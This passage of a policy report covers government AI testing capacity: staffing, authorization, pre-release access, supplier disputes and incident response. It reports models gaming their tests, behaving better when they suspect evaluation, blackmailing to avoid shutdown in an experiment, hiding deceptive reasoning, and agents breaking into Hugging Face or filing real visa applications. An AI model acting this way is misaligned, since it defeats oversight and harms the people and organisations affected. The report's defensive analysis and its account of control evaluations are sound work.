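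Defense AI offices are harder to compare. In December 2023, the US Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon had not defined its AI workforce and so could not count it. In Britain, the Alan Turing Institute, a national research institute, offered £45,505 to £51,465 in June 2026 for work in its defense directorate on a government AI security program. It also advertised a two-year team lead post at £70,179 to £85,000. AISI salaries start at £65,000, so public bodies that need similar people may hire them away from each other.

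AISI reaches its higher salaries by adding a technical allowance to ordinary civil service pay. At the top level, the base salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. Other governments could copy this without rewriting their pay scales. The United States already has special grades for senior scientists that pay more than the ordinary scale.

No allowance will match what the companies pay. OpenAI's average stock award, reported by The Wall Street Journal in December 2025, is nearly eight times AISI's top salary. Yet The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that many AISI staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages. AISI can offer them access to unreleased models, freedom to publish and influence at the top of government.

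CAISI has been losing some of these advantages. In April, the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments.

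In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House. The move might bring the testing center influence and money, but critics told the Associated Press that it could politicize the center's findings. More money alone would not solve the problems that staff cannot publish and leaders keep leaving.

### Ways to bring people in

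| Route | Speed | Cost | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hiring | About 100 days on average, before clearance | About $350,000 a year for a technical post, including overheads | Low if the person sells any shares in AI companies |
| Term appointment | Months, often in groups | Similar to direct hiring | The person may want a job at a company under test |
| Secondment from a company | Weeks to months | Low if the company keeps paying | High |
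| National laboratory | Weeks if staff already have clearance | The laboratory's full costs | Moderate, since laboratories rely on developers for models |
| Contractor | Weeks under an existing contract | Usually more than an employee | High if the contractor also works for developers |
| Reserve forces | Months to join, days to call up | Pay for days served | High if the reservist's employer sells to the military |

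The $350,000 comes from IFP, which starts from a salary of $195,200 and multiplies it by 1.8. The other entries are rough guides.

Direct hiring builds the most lasting expertise if the government keeps the people it hires. The Biden administration's "AI talent surge" brought in more than 200 people by mid-2024. Layoffs in early 2025 fell heavily on employees in their first year or two, who had the least legal protection.

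The US Tech Force, launched in December 2025, aims to recruit about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms, with salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000. About 25,000 people expressed interest within days, which shows that there is no shortage of candidates for general technical posts. This is weaker evidence about the supply of specialists who can test frontier models. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that these specialists can easily earn more at companies, and he wants CAISI to recruit them for "tours of duty".

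The Tech Force also takes managers on leave from partner companies, which include OpenAI and Google. These managers can help build ordinary software, but they should not test their employer's models or a rival's. US criminal law already bars federal employees from working on official matters that affect their own finances. Following such rules can be expensive. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined, and the company's value may since have risen from about $4 billion to $900 billion.

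Wasil and colleagues propose placing government auditors inside AI companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. The auditors would stay on government pay and see far more than an outsider could. An agency would have to rotate them so that they didn't grow too close to the companies.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow staff from national laboratories, universities and some nonprofits, but not from companies, normally for up to two years. IFP considers these loans a stopgap that could not staff even a limited version of CAISI. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* offers guest researcher arrangements, which suit academics who want to keep their posts.

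Contractors can fill gaps quickly, but they often take their knowledge with them when they leave. In 2023, when the British government last counted, its cyber teams had 251 vacancies and 295 contractors, according to Church in Parliament's *Bishop of St Albans asks about government cybersecurity roles* (2025).

In June 2025, the US Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. Three of them worked for Palantir, Meta and OpenAI, companies that want government business. They were expected to serve about 120 hours a year, or three working weeks, which is enough time to give advice but not to run tests.

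### Clearance and nationality

The average federal hire took 101 days in fiscal 2023. A top-secret clearance took about eight months around the start of 2025. Someone who starts a two-year term before being cleared therefore spends about a third of it unable to work on the most sensitive tasks.

If nobody can start without clearance, the two delays add up to about 11 months. An agency that looks for a replacement only after each two-year appointee leaves will leave each post empty for about 11 months in every 35, or nearly a third of the time. It can avoid most of this by recruiting a year ahead and giving new staff unclassified work while they wait for clearance.

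Normally, only US citizens can get top-secret clearance, which also excludes much of the field. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38 percent of the leading AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, and 37 percent in the United States. Some of those who studied in China have since become US citizens, but many have not.

Britain varies its clearance requirements more from job to job. AISI's misuse team can consider applicants of any nationality and requires only basic checks before they start, though it strongly prefers people eligible for a higher clearance. An American leads the work on breaking safeguards in AISI's wider red team. The program manager on the cyber team needs security clearance, which normally requires five years of UK residence. Setting the clearance for each post, rather than for the whole office, gives an agency many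 more candidates.

### How users go wrong

Most of an agency's users will never build a test, and a short course on writing prompts may not help them. In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. About 84 percent of those working without AI found the right answer, compared with 70 percent of those using GPT-4 and 60 percent of those who used it after a short introduction to prompting.

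In an aircraft-identification exercise with 9,000 adults in nine countries, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to trust it too much, while those with the most experience were more careful. A brief introduction to AI could therefore leave staff overconfident in it.

Others barely use the tools. In a Danish survey of 25,000 workers, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that 83 percent used chatbots where employers encouraged it, compared with 47 percent elsewhere. Employers who encourage chatbots may also attract workers who would use them anyway, so encouragement probably explains only part of the gap. Sometimes staff lack access. According to IFP, the US agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still did not have Claude Mythos weeks after its release.

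Heavy use of AI can also erode skill. When doctors at four Polish clinics performed colonoscopies without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of them before the clinics introduced an AI aid and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed. In a randomized trial with nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students, those who practiced mathematics with GPT-4 scored 17 percent lower on a later exam without it than those who had practiced without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

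Practice with a failing system seems to help. In 2008, Elin Bahner and colleagues trained engineering students to use an automated aid for diagnosing faults. Those who had seen it fail in training later checked its advice more carefully, though not carefully enough to remove the risk. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues reduced over-reliance with designs that made people think first, for example by asking for their own decision before showing the AI's, but people liked these designs less.

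These experiments were small or used older systems, but the methods take few resources to try. An agency could plant errors in routine AI output and tell users afterwards which ones they missed. For important assessments, analysts could write their own view before they see the model's output. They should also do some work without AI so that someone can take over when it fails.

### A minimum team for one test program

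Suppose an agency wants to test ten new models a year for their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Each test takes four people three weeks, plus four person-weeks to retest after the developer makes changes. That comes to 160 person-weeks a year. Building and repairing the tests takes another 160, for a total of 320. If each person has 44 working weeks a year after leave and training, the agency needs 7.3 people, or eight in practice.

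| Post | Number |
|---|---|
| Test builders | 5 |
| Cyber specialists | 3 |
| Secure-systems engineers, so that one can be absent | 2 |
| Program head and operations manager | 2 |
| Buyer and forecaster, half-time each | 1 |
| Total | 13 |

At IFP's figure of $350,000 per person, the staff would cost $4.55 million a year. IFP adds 10 percent for other overheads, for a subtotal of about $5 million. It then adds 10 percent of that subtotal for contractors and 8 percent for computing, which brings the program to about $5.9 million a year. Three similar programs for cyber, biological and nuclear threats would cost more than CAISI's entire funding in fiscal 2026, unless they shared staff.

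The computing share is probably too low. It allows $40,000 per model, and AISI has warned that low-budget tests can understate what a model can do (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). Ten times as much computing would raise the program's cost to $9.5 million.

### Which posts would last

While models keep improving, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, so an agency should treat test building as permanent work. IFP instead expects CAISI to need most of its test builders early, reasoning that a finished test can run for many years before it needs a major update. That would be true if progress stalled.

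If progress stalled, the forecaster would have less to do, and the buyer could bargain harder as more suppliers offered similar models. The agency would need cyber specialists and secure-systems engineers whether or not better models arrive, since it has networks to defend either way.

AI is most likely to take over the repetitive part of testing. The AI Security Institute's red team already uses an algorithm to send thousands of prompts to a model. In October, the institute introduced Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and decide what to examine closely. If such tools halved the time spent running tests, the team described above would save 80 person-weeks, or nearly two posts.

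Designing the tests looks harder to automate, since METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful. People should also make the final judgment about dangerous abilities, because a model used as a judge may share the faults of the model being tested. To stay good at making that judgment, specialists will have to keep reading some transcripts themselves, including ones the software has marked as harmless.

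## Testing, buying, deploying and updating models

From February 2024 to June 2026, a new model took the lead about every seven weeks on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. An agency that takes six months to approve a model will be three or four leaders behind when its staff start using it. Each new leader is usually only a little better than the last, but the top score rises by about seven points over six months. By a rule of thumb that Ramez Naam reports, a seven-point rise makes the leader's time horizon at 80 percent reliability about 2.6 times as long.

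Agencies need a procedure for adopting a much better model within weeks, and for rejecting or removing a bad one, without having to adopt every new leading model.

### From notice to replacement

The table follows one new model through an American agency. The division of responsibility is a suggestion, and other governments use different titles.

| Step | Who decides | Evidence needed | Usual delay | How failure shows |
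|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Developer | Release date, new abilities, known dangers | Commercial secrecy | Officials learn of the model from the news |
| Testing before release | Government testers and developer | Results on private tests, with safeguards reduced | Too few testers | Dangerous abilities surface after release |
| Threat assessment | Intelligence and cyber chiefs | What an attacker can now do that was out of reach before | Experts disagree about real-world use | Attackers use an ability that assessors dismissed |
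| Mission testing | Head of the office that will use the model | Scores on the agency's own work | No test set or no secure test machine | Staff redo the model's work |
| Contract | Contracting officer | Price, limits on use, terms for updates and exit | Argument over limits on use | Supplier changes or withdraws the model |
| Authorization to operate | Authorizing official | Security controls and remaining risks | Paperwork and a queue for reviewers | A breach, or staff turning to unapproved tools |
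| Limited use | Program head | Error rates and time saved on real work | Too few trained users | Users miss planted errors |
| Wider use | Agency leadership | Results that hold up in several offices | Shortage of computing or money | Errors rise in new kinds of work |
| Monitoring | A named system owner | Activity logs, repeated tests, user reports | Nobody has time to read the logs | An outsider notices the problem first |
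| Replacement | Program head and authorizing official | The new model does better, and the old one can be restored | Prompts and tools built around the old model | Work stops when the old model retires |

The threat assessment matters even if the agency never buys the model. Adversaries can use a public model from the day of its release, so the assessors should try to finish by then.

Mission testing needs more tasks than most offices expect. Suppose the current model gets 70 of 100 tasks right and the new one gets 75 of another 100. Chance alone could easily produce that gap. With 1,000 tasks each, a five-percentage-point gap would be fairly convincing. Giving both models the same tasks also helps, because neither can benefit from an easier set.

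The order of the steps matters as much as their length. If mission testing takes four weeks, the contract eight, the authorization 26 and limited use four, a model reaches wider use after 42 weeks, and the lead will have changed about six times. If the contract already covers the supplier's future models and the official has approved the platform in advance, the model reaches wider use after only the eight weeks of testing and limited use.

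### What the official approves

An authorization to operate is an official's decision to accept the security risk of running a system on a government network. It does not show that the model does its job well. The official can grant it in three ways, which differ greatly in speed. The times below are illustrative.

| Method | What happens when a new model arrives | Time | Changes of lead | Main weakness |
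|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full re-approval | Reviewers treat it as a new system | 26 weeks | 3 or 4 | Staff work with old models |
| Pipeline approval | The model goes live if it passes tests the official approved in advance | 3 weeks | Fewer than 1 | A gap in the tests affects every model |
| Tests triggered by material change | Reviewers test only what the change could affect | Days to 8 weeks | 0 or 1 | Someone may call a large change small |

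Since 2022, the Pentagon has allowed a form of pipeline approval, called continuous authorization, for ordinary software. To qualify, a team has to monitor its systems constantly, defend them actively and build software by an approved method. Models fit this scheme less well, because an update to a program usually changes a few known functions, while new weights can change any part of a model's behavior.

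It is sensible for an agency to approve the platform and the standard tests once, then review a model further when specific changes occur. The agency should run the standard tests every time the weights change, and deeper tests when the model gets new permissions, handles more sensitive data, or moves from drafting text to taking actions. Full re-approval is still worth the wait when an agency connects a model to weapons or lets it act on a classified network for the first time.

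Triggers work only if the agency knows that something has changed. A supplier that hosts a model can alter it without changing the model's name. The White House memorandum of June 2026 tells agencies to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. An agency can also run its standard tests every week and look for unexplained shifts in the scores.

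### The Pentagon's 30-day target

In January, the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Defense Department, told its digital and AI office to get the latest models to staff within 30 days of their public release. It also made this speed a primary criterion for buying models.

The department has missed the 30-day target for at least one major supplier. On February 9 it announced that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, the AI portal for its three million military and civilian staff, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*. In June, OpenAI expected the debut in early July, according to Konkel and Kelley (2026) in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*. The department did not announce ChatGPT's arrival until August 31, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. That was 203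 days after the first announcement, long enough for the leading model to change about four times at the usual rate. No OpenAI model released between the January order and the end of July could have reached the portal within 30 days.

This case doesn't show how quickly the department delivers updates from suppliers already on the portal. Google's Gemini was there from the start, and its updates may arrive much faster. Announcements are also an unreliable guide to when models become available. MeriTalk described Grok as already on the platform in February, whereas Vincent puts its arrival, alongside ChatGPT, in August. The department could show how long each model takes to reach staff by publishing its public release date and the date staff could first log in.

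The January order lists authorizations, testing and contracting among the "blockers" to remove. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. The order also encourages reciprocity, in which one part of the department accepts another's approval instead of repeating the work. This saves time at little risk if both offices use the model in the same way, but it is riskier if the first office approved a drafting tool and the second wants an agent that sends orders to suppliers.

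Officials are also trying to automate the paperwork for authorizations. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, describes a pilot in which AI agents do some of the compliance writing. This could shorten the queue, but a well-written security plan doesn't prove that anyone has put the controls in place. Reviewers would still have to check a sample of the controls on the real system.

After a new model is added to the portal, existing agents also need checking, because an agent built around one model may behave differently on its successor. By July, GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents, according to Edwards. At 15 minutes each, checking 100,000 agents would take 25,000 hours, or about a year's work for 14 people. Owners of important agents should therefore write automatic tests when they build the agents, and the department could switch off agents that nobody has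 used for months.

The order accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." That judgment is reasonable for a tool that summarizes unclassified documents for a person to read, but much harder to defend for an agent that can act before anyone reads its work.

### Access before release

An agency can meet a 30-day target more easily if testing starts before the model's public release. In the United States, this early testing happens mainly through CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their models, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of unreleased models.

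Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards, so that testers can see what the model could do if someone got around its refusals. Experts from other agencies can join the testing through the TRAINS Taskforce, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the agreements also allow testing in classified environments. A security agency with people on the taskforce could start its threat assessment weeks before release.

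President Trump added a second route on June 2 with an executive order that asks developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with outside partners. The government helps choose those partners. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

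Thirty days is barely enough to test a model, have the developer change it, and retest it. In the staffing example in "Finding and keeping the staff", testing and retesting take 28 days, which leaves the developer two days to make changes.

The order also covers only some dangers. Officials use a classified benchmark of advanced cyber abilities to decide which models qualify, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. A model that was unremarkable at hacking but unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon could fall outside the order. CAISI's agreements help because its tests also cover biological and chemical weapons.

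The White House finalized the framework for this testing in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It makes sense to keep the benchmark secret, since developers could otherwise train models to score just below the threshold. But outsiders can't easily tell whether companies are keeping their promises when the whole framework is secret.

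Britain's AI Security Institute has also relied on developers voluntarily giving it access. In late 2024 it worked with its American counterpart to test an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. Joint testing saves a developer from preparing the same model twice and lets each government check the other's methods.

Access that begins shortly before release still misses the months when a developer uses a model internally. Promises made in September 2026 might help. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment. Because these evaluators are not government officials, a government would still need an agreement on what they may tell it, how soon, and whether the company can remove them.

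In the United States, all these arrangements are voluntary. The June order rules out using its testing provisions to create mandatory licensing or preclearance, and CAISI has no permanent basis in law. A developer could withdraw if it disliked a finding or feared that officials would use early access against it. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents, but it exempts AI used only for national security and does not require a government test before release.

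### Why a clean test can mislead

Testers can trace the rules in ordinary software, but nobody can predict a large model's behavior by reading its weights. *Off Target* (2026), a CNAS working paper on AI alignment in national security, distinguishes unreliable models, which make mistakes at the task their operators set, from misaligned models, which pursue a different objective. A more capable version of a misaligned model may therefore do more harm.

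Such a model can look perfect in testing. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a course. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the right-hand end. In another, a robot arm learned to place itself between the camera and an object, so that the people scoring it thought it had grasped the object. Hidden faults like these are more likely to surface in war than in an office, because war is full of unfamiliar situations and an enemy will try to create more.

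Models may also behave better when they appear to recognize a test. In some alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be under evaluation, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. The model misbehaved more often when Anthropic suppressed the parts of it associated with this awareness.

If a model passes 300 independent test runs without misbehaving, testers can be 95 percent confident that it misbehaves less than about 1 percent of the time. But if it always behaves well when it suspects a test, and it suspects one in 80 percent of runs, only 60 runs are informative. The testers can then rule out only misbehavior rates above about 5 percent, and they can't be sure which 60 runs were informative. Realistic test environments, copied from the agency's own systems, are therefore worth their cost.

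These results come from 2025 models, and newer ones may behave differently. Some of the best-known experiments used contrived situations, such as a fictional company where the model could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. CNAS acknowledges that, as of March 2026, misbehavior had been more severe in experiments than in deployment. The incidents later that year took place during developers' own tests, but they affected real organizations.

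An agency can protect itself without first settling whether a model is misaligned. CNAS recommends control evaluations, in which a red team gets the same access as the model and tries to cause harm without setting off the safeguards. For example, the agency might give the team an AI agent's email account and have the team try to send out a planted file. If the team succeeds, the agent has too much access, even if the model behaved well in other tests.

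A model's chain of thought sometimes reveals a plan to deceive the user. If agencies reject every model that shows such reasoning, developers have an incentive to train models to hide it. Agencies should instead investigate the reasoning and ask the developer how they responded to it.

Models used for security work also need their own standard of good behavior. Companies generally train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but an intelligence officer may have to withhold information or deceive an adversary. Testers should therefore check that a model responds differently to the same request from an authorized user and an unauthorized one.

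Congress has required some of this work through the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which directs the Pentagon to develop standard ways of assessing AI models and the intelligence agencies to set testing standards that apply before they buy. The June memorandum separately gave defense and intelligence officials 120 days, until early October, to submit standard test methods for review.

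### Human review, permissions and rollback

Human review is the most common safeguard, and it weakens as models improve. If a model makes mistakes in 5 percent of its reports and reviewers catch 80 percent of them, 1 report in 100 leaves the office with an error. If a better model makes mistakes in only 1 percent of reports, but reviewers come to trust it and catch only 20 percent of them, 0.8 reports in 100 still leave with an error. The agency has paid for a model that makes four-fifths fewer mistakes, but the number that get past review has fallen by only a fifth. Agencies can check whether this is happening by planting errors in routine work and counting how many reviewers catch.

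Reviewing every action also takes time. If an agent took 200 actions a day and each check took two minutes, one person would spend nearly seven hours a day on review. Agencies should require advance approval for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a message outside the agency, deleting records or spending money. A reviewer can check a sample of the other actions afterwards.

Limits on permissions protect the agency even when a reviewer is careless. An agent should have its own account, so that staff can tell its actions from a person's. It should have access only to the files and network addresses its task requires. If the Anthropic model that filed real visa applications had been able to reach only its practice copy of the form, the exercise would have ended when the copy failed to load.

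CNAS expects pressure to relax such limits as models become more capable, because an analyst's agent is more useful if it can see more data. Some relaxations will be justified. The agency should treat each as a material change, retest the agent and record who approved the change.

Rollback means returning to the previous version of a model when the new one fails. To do this, an agency has to save the old model together with its prompts, tool settings and tests, since an old model may not work properly with new tools. It should also measure how long a rollback takes during limited use, before thousands of people depend on the system. Rollback can restore software, but it can't undo actions the model has already taken, such as sending an email or threatening a foreign government, which is another reason to require approval for them.

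Starting with a small group limits the damage while the agency looks for faults. If 100 users each make 20 requests a day and one answer in 1,000 contains a serious fault, the group will get about ten in a working week. With 10,000 users, there would be about 1,000.

### Supplier limits and the Anthropic dispute

Suppliers sometimes restrict how customers may use their models. The January strategy directed Pentagon buyers to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days, and to use models without policies that might limit lawful military applications. The dispute with Anthropic had begun several months earlier.

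Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. Talks broke down that September over the terms for putting Claude on GenAI.mil. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says it offered to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for all lawful uses.

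In late February 2026, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. In March, the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which stopped defense contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. The government had traditionally used this label for foreign adversaries.

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, and the results conflict. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that one designation was "illegal and baseless" and amounted to retaliation for the company's public criticism, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. She also found that the Pentagon's risk assessment rested on a basic misunderstanding of how the technology works. Her ruling does not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude.

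A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1 on September 25. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorized. In the majority's view, the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The ruling covers defense work and does not bar Anthropic from other federal work.

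On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the judges had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to any government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) argued from three earlier cases that the full court would probably agree to rehear Anthropic's case. As of late November, the ban on defense work remains in effect.

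Each side has a reasonable concern. A commander cannot depend on a system that its supplier might alter during an operation. Amodei argues that today's models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and that his limits concern broad areas of use, not individual operations. These positions would be easier to reconcile if contracts separated limits on use from control over the system. When a limit is written down, an agency can plan to give that work to another supplier. To prevent changes it doesn't know about and so can't plan for, it can run a fixed version on machines it controls.

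Freezing a model's version would not remove refusals the developer has already trained into it. Mission testing should therefore count how often the model refuses lawful tasks, regardless of which uses the contract allows.

### Contracts that make it possible to switch

The dispute also shows how long a switch can take. The Pentagon planned to finish removing Anthropic's products by September 30, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*. That was seven months after the president's order, despite strong political pressure to move quickly.

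Agencies may have to make similar switches again. The June memorandum directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but it allows waivers of up to a year, which can cover testing and sharing threat intelligence. A security agency would have good reason to ask for a waiver, because it needs to know what a banned supplier's model can do in an adversary's hands.

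A more ordinary problem is that a supplier may retire a model before the agency has approved a replacement. If the supplier gives 60 days' notice and approval takes six months, staff would have no approved model for about four months. The contract should therefore require a notice period longer than the agency's approval time, or the agency should have a second approved model ready.

A good contract keeps the model version fixed, gives the agency time to test each update before it takes effect, and states every limit on use. It also lets the agency keep its logs, prompts and test results when it leaves the vendor. Custom training is harder to move because a competitor can't use weights adapted from another company's model, but the agency can keep the training data and use it to train a new model.

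The January strategy requires modular designs, with interfaces documented well enough for another company to connect its product without the main contractor's help. This makes replacement possible, though not necessarily quick. An agency can find out how quickly it could switch by running its mission tests on a second supplier's model every few months and moving one small team to it for a day.

CNAS recommends buying from at least two independent developers for sensitive work, partly so that one company's model can check another's. The check is weaker if both models were trained on similar data or one was trained on the other's outputs. Using two suppliers also costs more. For routine drafting, an approved backup that isn't in daily use is probably enough.

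### Reporting and handling incidents

Governments can learn of an incident late even when a company acts openly. From July 11 to 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI discovered on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. Officials relying on OpenAI could not have learned the likely cause until nine days after the attack began.

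A reporting deadline alone would not have fixed this. Under the proposed FRONTIER Act's 72-hour limit, OpenAI could have waited until July 23 to report if the 72 hours had started when it identified its agents. Developers also need monitoring that detects such behavior within hours, and governments need one office that receives reports from both victims and developers so that its staff can connect them.

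The visa applications show a different gap, in incident reporting. Anthropic's model filed the first of them in May, but the White House task force that now demands immediate disclosure did not exist until October. Until the law requires such reports, an agency can use its contracts to make suppliers report incidents involving the models it uses, including incidents at other customers or in the supplier's own tests.

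Contracts should also count as an incident any action outside the limits the operator set, whether or not it caused harm. The June memorandum defines AI incident response in terms of degraded performance and the loss or spillage of data, including malfunctions and attacks. That definition fits the visa applications poorly, because the model worked well enough to complete part of a real government form and nobody lost any data.

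When an incident happens, the officer on duty should be able to suspend the agent's accounts without asking permission. Staff should save the logs before they restart anything, since a restart can erase the record of what the agent did. They can then work out which systems it reached, undo what they can and tell anyone affected. A first report within a day needs only the model version, what the agent did, what access it had and whether it is still running, and staff can report the cause later.

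The agency should then add the failure to its standard tests and run them on every model it uses, including the one it would roll back to. Other agencies may be running the same version with the same permissions, so they need the first report as soon as the central office has it.
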